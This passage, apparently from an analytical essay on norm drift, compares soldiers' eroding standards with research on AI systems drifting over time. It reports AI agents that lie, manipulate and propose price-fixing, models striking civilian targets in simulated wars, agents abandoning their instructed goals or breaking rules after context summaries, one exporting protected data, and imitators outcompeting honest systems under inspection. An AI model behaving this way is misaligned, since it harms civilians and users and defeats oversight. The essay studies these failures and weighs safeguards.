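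Some of the worst hostility came from home. The commander of the veterans' post in Cumberland, Maryland, told CBS News that people there called Darby a rat and a traitor, and that he partly agreed. The town held a vigil for members of the unit, including the accused, but not for Darby. According to AlterNet's *The Town the Torturers Came From*, soldiers' families hung yellow ribbons and posters, and a local shop's counter held a petition to free one of the accused. Fox News reported that close relatives of Darby called him a traitor. The Army judged it unsafe for him to go home, and he and his wife lived on a base with bodyguards for nearly six months.

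A postmaster in nearby Corriganville told Deseret News that most people there were proud of Darby and a few were angry. Nobody polled the residents, and journalists tend to seek out the angriest people. But the case shows a difficulty with relying on close ties to home. The 372nd was a reserve company, and many of its soldiers came from small towns in the same area, so the people who might have judged the guards were often their relatives and neighbours.

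Opinion polls on My Lai are better evidence about a whole country. A court-martial convicted Calley of murder on 29 March 1971 and sentenced him to life imprisonment. The website Famous Trials reproduces four polls from the following weeks.

| Poll, April 1971 | Adults asked | Supported the court's decision | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the White House, on the verdict and life sentence together | 1,090 | 7% | 78% |
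| Gallup for Newsweek, on the murder verdict | 522 | 11% | 77% |
| Harris, on the guilty verdict | 1,600 | 24% | 65% |
| Opinion Research, on what President Nixon should do | 973 | 9% (uphold the sentence) | 79% (free Calley or cut the sentence) |

These numbers make the public look more tolerant of the massacre than it was. Gallup asked people who disapproved of the verdict for their reasons. Only 15 percent of the whole sample said what happened at My Lai was not a crime, while 56 percent said many others shared responsibility. Levesque found that many soldiers who reported atrocities also saw Calley as a scapegoat and wanted senior officers and policy-makers to answer for the crimes. People could therefore oppose the verdict because they had a strict standard and thought the court had punished too few people.

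The outcome was still lenient, and public sympathy worked against the punishment. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* describes an Atlanta printer who could barely keep up with demand for "Free Calley" stickers, and a Texas senate resolution calling for a presidential pardon. Harris found that 77 percent of Americans agreed that the soldiers had only followed orders, an excuse that would not encourage a soldier to refuse. Officials reduced Calley's sentence twice, and he was paroled in 1974, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *William Calley Convicted*. No court convicted anyone else for the massacre.

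### Leave and repeated tours

Soldiers in Iraq could usually contact their families. In the 2007 survey by the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, only about a fifth of junior soldiers said that difficulty communicating with home troubled them a lot. Yet most did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person, so being able to call home was not enough to correct them. Ties to home also weakened during tours. About 6 percent of married sergeants were planning a divorce or separation in the first few months of a tour, and more than 20 percent were by the fourteenth month.

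Leave did not clearly refresh soldiers either. About 20 percent of those surveyed had taken rest leave outside the war zone. In interviews, soldiers and mental health staff described the period just after mid-tour leave as difficult for morale and mental health. The survey did not record when soldiers took leave, so nobody could compare their conduct before and after.

Repeat deployments come closest to testing whether going home restores soldiers' restraint. After the 2006 survey, the New York Times reported that multiple tours made soldiers more likely to lash out at civilians, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The larger 2007 survey found no such link. Time at home may have restored soldiers' restraint, but the survey would have given the same result if earlier tours had not eroded it, or if the worst offenders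 had left the Army before they could deploy again.

Time at home between deployments did not fully restore soldiers' mental health. Among male sergeants nine months into a tour, about 19 percent of those on a second deployment had symptoms of depression, anxiety or acute stress, compared with 27 percent of those on a third or fourth. The Sun Journal reported that the 2006 survey team had recommended shorter tours or longer intervals between them, so that troops could "reset mentally". *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces* reports that limits on total time deployed seem to protect British soldiers against PTSD, distress and severe alcohol problems. These findings do not show that longer breaks change how soldiers treat civilians.

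### Decompression and reintegration programmes

Many armies give returning troops a short period of rest, called decompression, before they go on leave. *Deployment-related mental health support*, a comparison of countries that served in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, found some version of it in every country studied. One stated aim of decompression was to begin restoring soldiers so that they could deploy again. Families did not take part, so soldiers had a break from the war but spent it with their unit.

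*Returning home from a full-scale armed conflict* (Karolaakso, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies and reports on decompression and other brief support for returning soldiers. The main American programme was Battlemind, which taught soldiers to adapt their wartime ways of coping to life at home. The table gives the designs and results of the most informative studies.

| Programme | Design | Result |
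|---|---|---|
| British decompression | 3,071 personnel, not randomised; statistical adjustment for differences | Fewer PTSD and physical symptoms, less harmful drinking; no easier readjustment |
| US Air Force decompression | 3,143 personnel, not randomised | Fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression over six months; no such difference in medical records |
| Battlemind just after a year in Iraq | 2,297 soldiers, randomised by platoon; 1,060 at four-month follow-up | Fewer PTSD symptoms, but only after heavy combat |
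| Battlemind four months after return | 1,645 soldiers, randomised by platoon | Fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression six months later |
| Battlemind against ordinary stress training | 2,439 soldiers | No difference in symptoms after three months |
| Writing about the return to civilian life | 1,292 veterans, compared with peers who did not write | Less anger, less anxiety and more employment after six months |

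The best evidence comes from the Battlemind trials, but the effects were modest even among soldiers who had seen heavy combat. More than half of the soldiers in the first trial were missing at follow-up. The decompression studies are weaker because soldiers who go through decompression may differ from those who fly straight home in ways that researchers cannot fully adjust for. In *Can mental health and readjustment be improved in UK military personnel*, the British study in the table, the mental health benefits were greatest for those who had seen low or moderate levels of combat. Castro (2014), in *The US framework for understanding, preventing, and caring for the mental health*, describes Battlemind as the only rigorously validated military mental health training, though he helped test it.

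Medical Xpress (2015) reported on a British study that assessed troops at decompression and again three and six months later. Their PTSD symptoms had increased, and most said that other people did not understand what they had been through. If soldiers expect not to be understood, they may be less likely to tell their families about abuse, though the researchers did not ask about that.

Karolaakso and colleagues describe no results on how soldiers treated civilians on a later deployment. The studies cover symptoms, drinking, relationships, willingness to seek help and satisfaction with the programmes. Because the review was about mental health, its search might have missed a study of conduct. The writing exercise might improve conduct indirectly, because it reduced anger, which the 2006 survey in Iraq linked to mistreating civilians. But PTSD, which most of these programmes target, was only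 weakly linked to misconduct in Iraq.

Studies of Vietnam veterans suggest that civilian life did not fully undo the effects of war. *Psychiatric diagnoses and punishment for misconduct* cites a 1984 study in which veterans who had taken part in wartime violence were more likely to be arrested and convicted afterwards, even when the researchers allowed for differences that predated their service. Another study linked exposure to atrocities with violence against other people after the war. Both findings are associations, and they concern crime at home rather than on another tour. Checkel (2017) similarly argues in *Socialization and violence* that a group's norms persist to varying degrees in people who leave it.

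Researchers could test the effect on later deployments. The Army has already randomised platoons to Battlemind and has survey questions about hitting civilians and destroying property. Soldiers change units between tours, so researchers would need to follow individuals and ask them those questions on their next deployment. They would also need to record how long each soldier spent at home and whether he returned to the same leaders, because a programme that calms soldiers may do little if they go back to a unit where abuse is normal.

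## Arguments that machines would drift less than soldiers, or more

Neither returning home nor resting reliably restores soldiers' standards, so an army might prefer to give some decisions to machines whose standards don't drift. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that such machines are possible, but his argument concerns robots that obey rules written by people. More recently, other researchers have argued that AI systems left to learn by themselves, training on their own output, would almost inevitably lose their standards.

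### Robots without fear or anger

Arkin argued in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009) that robots could be more humane on the battlefield than soldiers, because engineers can build them without fear, anger, frustration or a desire for revenge. He gave his reasons more fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier who is unsure whether a man is armed may shoot to protect himself, but a robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Robots can carry better sensors than human eyes and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. They can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the view that this tendency contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

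His last reason was that robots working alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and that their presence alone might restrain people. He repeated this point a decade later in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020). It addresses a weakness in relying on soldiers to report each other, since many of those surveyed in Iraq did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. But a report only helps if somebody acts on it, and commanders at Abu Ghraib did too little about the Red Cross's report.

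Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He lists conditions that writers on military law and ethics have blamed for war crimes, including heavy losses, turnover among commanders, poor training and unclear orders. Several of these were present at Abu Ghraib or Mahmudiyah, so a machine unaffected by them would avoid some causes of norm drift. Other causes would remain, since NASA's managers drifted with no enemy to hate, and the Australian soldiers who first planted weapons on the dead may simply have wanted to avoid awkward questions.

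### The robot that Arkin designed

The machine that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* could hardly drift, because it learned very little from battle. It would fire only if a mission rule required it to and no rule from the laws of war forbade it. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the component that enforced these rules. If an action might break one, the governor would warn the operator and make the robot plan again.

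Arkin and his colleagues did not use neural networks or similar machine learning in any part of the system that enforced the rules. One component could adjust the rules based on experience, but never during a mission, and the operator had to receive an explanation of each change before sending the robot out again.

Arkin and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Walzer's description of something close to norm drift, in which the laws of war can erode slowly when a cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less. They wanted robots to obey the law whatever the consequences, and only people would be able to override this. An override that allowed a forbidden attack would need two people, and the system would automatically report it to military lawyers and international authorities. They thought it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override.

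The component that adjusted the rules used a form of simulated guilt. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that unexpectedly heavy battle damage would make the robot change its behavior to make such damage less likely. He demonstrated this only in simulation. The mechanism should push conduct toward restraint, as long as the robot receives honest reports of the damage. A robot that relied on the Australian reports that described fleeing people as manoeuvring tactically would have had no reason to change its behavior.

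Arkin therefore avoided drift mainly by limiting what the robot could learn. An army that retrains its targeting software every month gives up this protection unless people inspect each new version as carefully as Arkin's operator had to inspect each rule. That is much harder, because people can't read a neural network's weights the way they read a rule.

### Replies from critics

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objected that the governor depended on sensing software that nobody had built. It could apply a rule about civilians only if another program identified them. The law gives little guidance for writing that program, because it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and leaves the rest to common sense. AI has improved enormously since 2012, so this objection is now weaker. Sharkey's warning that machines can go wrong in ways no human would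 has held up better. It matters for drift because officers who watch for familiar kinds of misconduct may miss an unfamiliar one.

Sharkey also thought it was a mistake to call a robot ethical. If a care-home owner keeps elderly residents cold, a court might make him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. The people who required it made the moral decision, and someone could still change the setting. The same is true of a robot with fixed rules. Canadian commanders in Somalia loosened the rules for shooting at thieves, and they could have given a robot the looser rules too.

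Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that emotions also protect civilians. Compassion can stop a soldier from killing, and troops may refuse a dictator's order to fire on their own people, whereas robots would feel no compassion and would not refuse. Without emotions, soldiers at My Lai might have killed fewer people, but fewer of them might have refused to shoot. Nobody knows which effect would be larger across a whole war, because inquiries investigate atrocities that happened and rarely record those that compassion prevented.

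Human Rights Watch added that punishing a commander or programmer would do nothing to change a robot, which feels no remorse. This is a serious problem for victims who want justice. But drift may be easier to correct in machines, because engineers can change a robot's software directly, while an army can only hope that punishment changes its soldiers.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks critics have underrated the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings, but he still finds such targeting ethically troubling. Arkin conceded in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots would outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

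### A system that learns only from itself

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, consider the kind of learning that Arkin ruled out. They claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep learning from itself, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time. Their argument compares two probability distributions, one giving how likely the system is to produce each possible output and the other how likely it ought to be.

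P_t is the system's output distribution in round t of its learning, and P_t(z) is the probability that it produces output z. If there are several agents, P_t mixes their outputs and leaves out whatever the system's filter rejects. The reference distribution, π*, gives the probability that each output would have if the system met human safety standards perfectly. Nobody can write π* down, so it serves only as a theoretical benchmark.

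The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Dongre and colleagues used for long conversations:

D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)]

For each output, the formula compares the two probabilities and weights the comparison by how often the reference distribution produces that output. Suppose a targeting adviser assessing a doubtful building can either ask for a second source or recommend a strike, and π* gives these options probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. The divergence is 0 if the adviser's probabilities are the same, 0.37 if it asks half the time, and 1.76 if it asks only 10 percent of the time.

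In each round, the system produces N samples of output, and every agent adjusts its weights to make those samples as probable as possible. The new weights then produce the next round's samples. Wang and colleagues call the system isolated if π* influences each new state only through the previous one. No person corrects the data, and the system's own filter changes along with the rest of the system.

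The proof begins with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Processing a record cannot add information about a source the processor can no longer access, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot recover a detail the first copy lost. The inequality here is I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t), where Θ_t denotes the weights of all the agents in round t and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

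If an act has probability p, N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Training on samples that miss the act does nothing directly to preserve it. Wang and colleagues assume that whenever a round's data contain neither the act nor anything similar, the act's probability falls on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. So if the system rarely does something that π* calls for, that behavior should keep fading, and the divergence should grow.

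### An act of restraint over twenty rounds

Suppose a system refuses a certain kind of unlawful request in one of every 10,000 outputs, and each training round uses 1,000 samples. The chance that a round contains no such refusal is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 percent. If each round without a refusal lowers the probability of refusal by 10 percent, and a round with one leaves it unchanged, then about 18 of 20 rounds will lower it, leaving roughly 0.9^18, or 15 percent, of the original probability. The true figure is slightly lower, about 13 percent, because rounds without a refusal become more common as refusals become rarer.

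Suppose a person breaks the system's isolation for this act by adding one example of the refusal to each round's data. The refusal is then never absent from the data, so the assumed 10 percent loss never happens. It also makes up at least one in 1,001 training examples, about ten times its original share, so the system would probably become more likely to refuse.

However, the person has to know which example to add. A system may have hundreds of rare forms of restraint, and an example of one may do nothing to preserve the others. The person's own standard also has to be sound, because officers who have come to accept strikes based on a single source would teach the system to accept them too.

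Larger samples help too. With 100,000 samples in each round, the refusal would be missing from only about one round in 22,000. In this example, learning from a small amount of one's own output contributes to the loss as much as isolation does.

### Testing the claim of impossibility

Under the data processing inequality, information about the standard cannot rise, but it can stay the same, so the inequality does not establish that safety must decline. A model that nobody retrains, for example, keeps all the information it had. Knowing a rule also does not guarantee following it. The Australian soldiers who killed prisoners knew that the law forbade it, and an AI system could likewise retain an accurate record of a rule while breaking it.

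So the claim assumes that absent behavior decays, which can fail in several ways. For example, a model trained on many examples of restraint may keep a rare form of it because the forms are alike. Wang and colleagues allow for this by requiring similar acts to be absent too. If those acts together make up one output in 500, a round of 1,000 samples would miss all of them only about 14 percent of the time, and about three-quarters of the refusal's probability would survive 20 rounds.

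The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the refusal is absent. When the refusal appears among 1,000 samples, it makes up at least ten times its usual share of the data, so training could make it more likely. If its probability roughly doubled in those rounds, the average probability across many such systems would stay level, although the refusal would still become rarer in most of them.

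Wang and colleagues assume in their theorem that the system already almost never does something that π* calls for fairly often. They do not prove that a well-behaved system will reach that stage. Their formal conclusion is that isolated learning "typically" degrades safety, which is more cautious than the "impossible" in the paper's abstract.

Their measure may also miss the losses that matter most in war, because it gives little weight to rare behavior, even a refusal that would stop a massacre. If π* gives the refusal the same one-in-10,000 probability that the system started with, losing 85 percent of that probability raises the divergence by only about 0.0001.

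A frozen copy of the original model poses another problem for the claim. Engineers could store one inside an otherwise isolated system and use it to judge each round's data. This would add no new information about human standards, but it would preserve the original model's judgement. Whether the system would still count as isolated depends partly on the definition, but in practice the frozen copy would act as an outside standard because the learning agents could not change it. The copy would keep any faults the original had, and it might judge new situations badly.

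Standards could still plausibly fade in this way without anyone deciding to drop them. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens and, if so, how quickly.

### Experiments on a small model and cases from Moltbook

Wang and colleagues ran two self-teaching systems for 20 rounds each, using a small language model, Qwen3-8B. In the first system, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and each round's results updated both agents' weights. In the second, agents discussed a topic and saved summaries to a shared memory. After each round, the researchers tried to make the models comply with 50 harmful requests, using an automatic attack that adds specially chosen text to each request. They also tested how truthfully the models answered 817 questions.

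Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the one that updated its weights, the average harmfulness of its answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The system with a memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly but its truthfulness faster. These results fit the theory, but a starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well on the original model. The researchers also did not run a comparable system that received outside corrections, so they cannot tell whether isolation caused the decline or whether any further training of this kind would have done the same.

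The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one case, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined and wrote doctrine for it. In another, an agent posted steps for destroying human civilization, and some replies added details in the name of academic discussion. Other agents developed a symbolic language that people would struggle to read.

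These cases are weak evidence for the theorem. Wang and colleagues attribute the civilization thread to the growing context of a long exchange, which would be a different mechanism from a model retraining on its own output. They selected striking threads and did not measure how common such behavior was or whether it increased over time. Some of the behavior was also less alarming than they suggest. When an agent posted a secret access key, other agents joked about it but also warned against using the key and advised replacing it.

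Moltbook was probably not isolated. The paper calls it a "closed" system in some places and "open-ended" in others. One case begins with what the paper describes as a user's post urging AI systems to overthrow humanity, and the agent that responded kept repeating an irrelevant compliment about software. If people could post, or could tell their agents what to post, the cases do not show what happens without human influence. People may have started some of the trouble.

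### When the mix of systems changes

Standards can also fall across a population even if no single system changes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems compete for resources and the more successful types become more common. An aligned system uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to copy itself. People can favor aligned systems by restoring them after failures or giving them extra resources, and for a time people also control which systems may multiply.

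Suppose this control ends and people do not favor aligned systems in any other way. If serving people takes 5 percent of a system's resources, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls by about 5 percent in each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment). With 50 such cycles in one human generation, the ratio falls to 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, of its starting value.

The shift is far slower if people keep favoring aligned systems. In three simulated cases, at least 87 percent of behavior was still aligned one human generation after control ended. Alignment typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its long-run level of 20 to 48 percent. So a population could appear safe for decades while heading toward a much lower level of alignment.

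Lo and Zhao also found that harsher control does not always help. If inspectors sometimes mistake honest systems for self-directed ones, very strong penalties hurt the honest systems too, and systems that merely imitate good behavior outcompete them. In one illustrative case, genuine compliance prevailed only when the penalty reduced a system's copying by between about 12 and 56 percent.

The paper presents its results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities in the model are so hard to estimate. Humans are also unlikely to lose control of a weapon that an army buys and maintains. A more immediate danger is that the army itself selects for lower standards. If it kept replacing its targeting software with whichever version had produced the most approved strikes, cautious versions would disappear even though people made every choice.

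### Restoring, updating and objecting

Engineers can undo drift in a way that armies cannot, by restoring a checkpoint exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model at regular intervals and rolling them back if they have drifted too far. They also suggest human review of the training data and regular deletion of old memories, but they tested none of these ideas.

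Engineers can miss a large drift if they compare each new version only with the previous one. Suppose an army accepts a new version of its targeting adviser if it asks for a second source at least 95 percent as often as the previous version did. Twenty versions could each ask 4 percent less often than the last and pass every test, and the final one would ask 44 percent as often as the original. NASA made the same mistake with its shuttle flights. If the army had compared each version with the original, it would have rejected the second of the twenty. But restoring the original throws away whatever the adviser has learned about the enemy, so commanders in the middle of a campaign may resist it.

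A single update can reach every copy of a program, so corrections and mistakes both spread quickly. The ethics training that seemed to help one American brigade in Iraq took about two months to deliver, while a software fix could reach a whole army in a day. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some neighbouring units kept their standards while others lost them, and comparing the two helped investigators see what had gone wrong. If every unit uses the same weights, no copy keeps the old standard for comparison. Lo and Zhao note that systems with shared weights or infrastructure can also fail together. An army could reduce this risk by updating some units later than others, though those units would have to wait for any improvements.

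Identical copies of a system are also unlikely to catch one another's drift. Joseph Darby reported the guards at Abu Ghraib because he judged their photographs differently from the soldiers who had posed for them. A second copy of a drifted adviser would probably approve what the first one recommends, because its standard has moved by the same amount. Engineers can add a separate check, as Arkin's governor attempted early on, but the check will drift too unless its rules are kept out of the retraining.

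The people who can overrule the machine need checking too. Arkin and colleagues suggested that an override should require approval from the operator and, ideally, his immediate superior. In Somalia the company commander had allowed the abuse of prisoners, so a second approval from within the unit might have been easy to get. The automatic report to lawyers and international authorities would have been the stronger safeguard, because people outside the unit would have learned what was happening.

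## Experiments on AI systems during long tasks

An AI system's behavior can change during a single operation as its context grows, even if its weights are fixed. Most experiments on this kind of change simulate businesses, hospitals and software projects, but one simulates war.

### Simulated wars that grew deadlier

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts to see which targets language models would attack. Each conflict began with a fictional country launching a surprise attack on its neighbour and lasted 14 one-day turns. In each conflict, a single model made the decisions for all six countries. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 were each used in 30 conflicts. Every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included peace talks, sanctions and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets, five hit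 "dual-use" targets such as power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five hit civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Drinkall measured the models' tolerance for civilian deaths by giving each kind of dual-use or civilian strike a simulated non-combatant casualty value. He searched a database of real conflicts from 2015 to 2024 for attacks on each kind of target, picked the three deadliest clear cases and averaged the deaths. For railway stations, the three attacks killed 61, 18 and 12 civilians, so a strike on a station counts as 30. A bridge counts as 5 and a residential area as 221. Strikes on military targets have no value and are left out of the average value. The values are rough, and the paper lists a refugee camp as 86 in one place and 64 in another, so they are better for comparing models and turns than for predicting deaths.

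| | Turns 1–4 | Turns 5–9 | Turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average casualty value, all models** | 16.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 37.4 |
| **Turns with a strike on a civilian target, all models** | 2.5% | 10.9% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 6.7% | 15.3% | 47.3% |

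The growing civilian share of strikes, shown in the lower half of the table, probably explains much of the increase in the upper half. If dual-use strikes averaged 15 and civilian strikes 130, for example, an increase in the civilian share from about 1 percent to 11 percent would raise the overall average from 16.5 to 27.7.

Any attack on a purely civilian target breaks the rule of distinction. LLaMA-3.1 broke it at least once in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent. Half the actions the models could choose from were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. No human officers played the same scenario for comparison, and all three models are several generations old by late 2026.

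### An escalating war or a changing standard

The rise looks like norm drift, but the war was also getting worse. By the later turns, the countries had suffered more attacks, and the model's daily briefing listed more past strikes, including those by the country it was playing. The briefing also gave the day number out of 14, which showed how few turns remained for anyone to retaliate. A model whose standard never changed might attack a hospital on day 12 because it would have done the same on day 1 in those circumstances. The surveys of American soldiers in Iraq raised a similar problem, since combat accounted for the apparent effect of time.

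Whether the strikes were wrong does not depend on the cause, because the principle of distinction applies just as strictly late in a war. But the cause does affect the remedy. Clearing the record would help if the record had changed the model's choices, but not if the fighting had changed them.

Researchers could separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the model's own past conduct by giving the late situation to the same model in a fresh context. Drinkall's software already wrote a new briefing every day, so this would take little extra work. The researchers would take day 12 of a conflict, keep the day number, and describe the damage, the threats and the enemy's attacks, but leave out the country's own past strikes. If the model attacked civilian targets as often as before, the situation would explain the rise. If it attacked them less, the record of its own conduct must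 have contributed. The opposite test would add a long record of strikes to the briefing for a calm early day. Drinkall ran neither test, so his study is good evidence that the models' conduct got worse, but it doesn't show why.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their classifier found lies, manipulation, price-fixing proposals or threats in 12.6 percent of the emails, although nobody had told the agents to deceive. An agent that had just received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of replying in kind, and one short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending one. Either increase would raise a 10 percent chance to about 15 percent. These are associations, but they suggest that an agent can behave worse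 under pressure, or after others behave badly, without any lasting change in its standards.

### Taking over a drifted agent's record

Other experiments keep the task constant and look for goal drift, an agent's departure from the objective in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues devised a widely used test in 2025. In their test, an agent manages an investment fund with instructions to pursue either profit or low emissions, while news and messages from investors push it toward the other goal. Several agents drifted, mainly because they continued the patterns in their context.

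Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift from the money that an agent had invested in line with its goal (S), the money it had invested against the goal (M) and the total budget (T):

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

An agent that follows its goal completely scores 0, and one that abandons it scores 1. If 70 percent of the money serves the goal and 30 percent works against it, the score is 0.3. Over 30 steps with profit as the goal, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models scored at or very near 0.

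The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch, generally drifted further from the goal. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and ten more on the real one before the newer models took over, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held, an error that would be missed by checking only new decisions.

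Handing over to a new agent resembles sending replacements into a unit whose norms have already slipped, as happened with junior soldiers in the Australian patrols. The newcomers might have behaved well in a fresh unit. But a soldier learns from comrades who can reward or punish him, while the agent had only a written record of its predecessor's actions. An army can't easily remove a unit's habits while keeping its knowledge, whereas engineers can give a new agent the current state of the fund without the old agent's transcript. Menon and colleagues did not test this.

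An agent's own past behavior can have the same effect. In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. The version of Claude that reasons at length usually switched too.

The effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in an emergency room. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. When models took over the record of an agent that had drifted, most returned to their instructions, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a fund. Each condition had only five runs. Drift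 here meant treating patients by medical need, so a low drift score is not always a sign of good conduct.

### Drift toward values learned in training

Agents may be more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicts with their training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a standing rule that favored one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It kept following the rule when the rule favored security. Because the task order was random, harder tasks at the end cannot explain the change, but the accumulating comments could.

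This is a little like Rives Duncan's explanation for the refusals at My Lai, that soldiers fell back on what they had learned before the Army. A similar tendency in an AI agent might protect civilians if a commander loosened the rules, but the direction of drift depends on the training. Grok Code Fast 1 was told to protect personal data and, under pressure, sometimes exported the data in full because doing so would be more useful. Nobody has shown whether an agent would drift toward military advantage or toward protecting civilians, the conflict that matters most for a targeting adviser.

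### Rules that drop out of the context

An agent can also lose a rule from its context during a long task. When the record grows too long, the software often replaces the older parts with a short summary, which engineers call compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow rules that were in the summarized part. An agent might read early on that it must not send email outside the company, do some unrelated work, and later receive a request to email an outside lawyer. Across seven models and nine such tasks, no agent broke a rule while the full record was in view. After one round of compaction, agents broke a rule 30 percent of the time. The rate was 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

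Chen traced the failures to the summaries. Agents almost never broke a rule when the summary included it, but broke it about 40 percent of the time when the summary left it out. GLM-5.1 seemed immune until Chen gave it summaries written by another model, and then it broke the rules in 53 percent of runs. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7 to 28 percent.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as spending limits, which agents would have no reason to follow unless told. They rose by only 6 points for norms that the models already follow from training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. For the hypothetical targeting adviser, the requirement for two independent sources would be a local rule, as would most rules of engagement. The adviser could stop following these rules overnight and still refuse an openly criminal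 order.

This differs from the gradual slide at NASA or in the Australian patrols. The rule disappears in one step, and the agent goes back to what it would have done without it. It may look the same from outside, though, because an adviser that followed its rules on the first day breaks them on the third without anyone deciding that it should.

AI systems may gradually stop following a prohibition even when it stays in the record. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents investigate a fictional software fault under eight formatting rules. In one model, Mistral Large 3, compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, but the model included a required incident number every time. Gamage found this pattern in three of the four models with detailed data, while the fourth,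 Gemma 4, followed nearly all the rules throughout. Formatting rules are far less serious than rules against killing, and nobody has checked whether more serious prohibitions fade at the same rate. If they do, an officer who checked only that the adviser's reports contained all the required entries would notice nothing wrong. The stock phrases in Australian reports misled headquarters in a similar way.

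### Whether drift levels off

If drift stops growing after a while, an army could measure it in a fairly short test and decide whether to accept it. Dongre and colleagues concluded that it does level off. To estimate the level, they fitted an equation in which D is the divergence from the reference model at one turn and ΔD is the change by the next:

ΔD = a + bD

The level is −a/b, the value of D at which the expected change is zero. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, giving 20.4. A negative b means that high values of D tend to fall back, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force restoring the model to its usual level.

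However, random scatter around a constant average also gives a b of about −1, because a more ordinary value usually follows an unusually high one. Several of the estimates are very close to −1, and a slow rise hidden in the scatter would give much the same number. One of the two experiments also lasted only eight turns. The results rule out a rapid and continuing increase within those conversations, but they provide little evidence about an operation that lasts for days.

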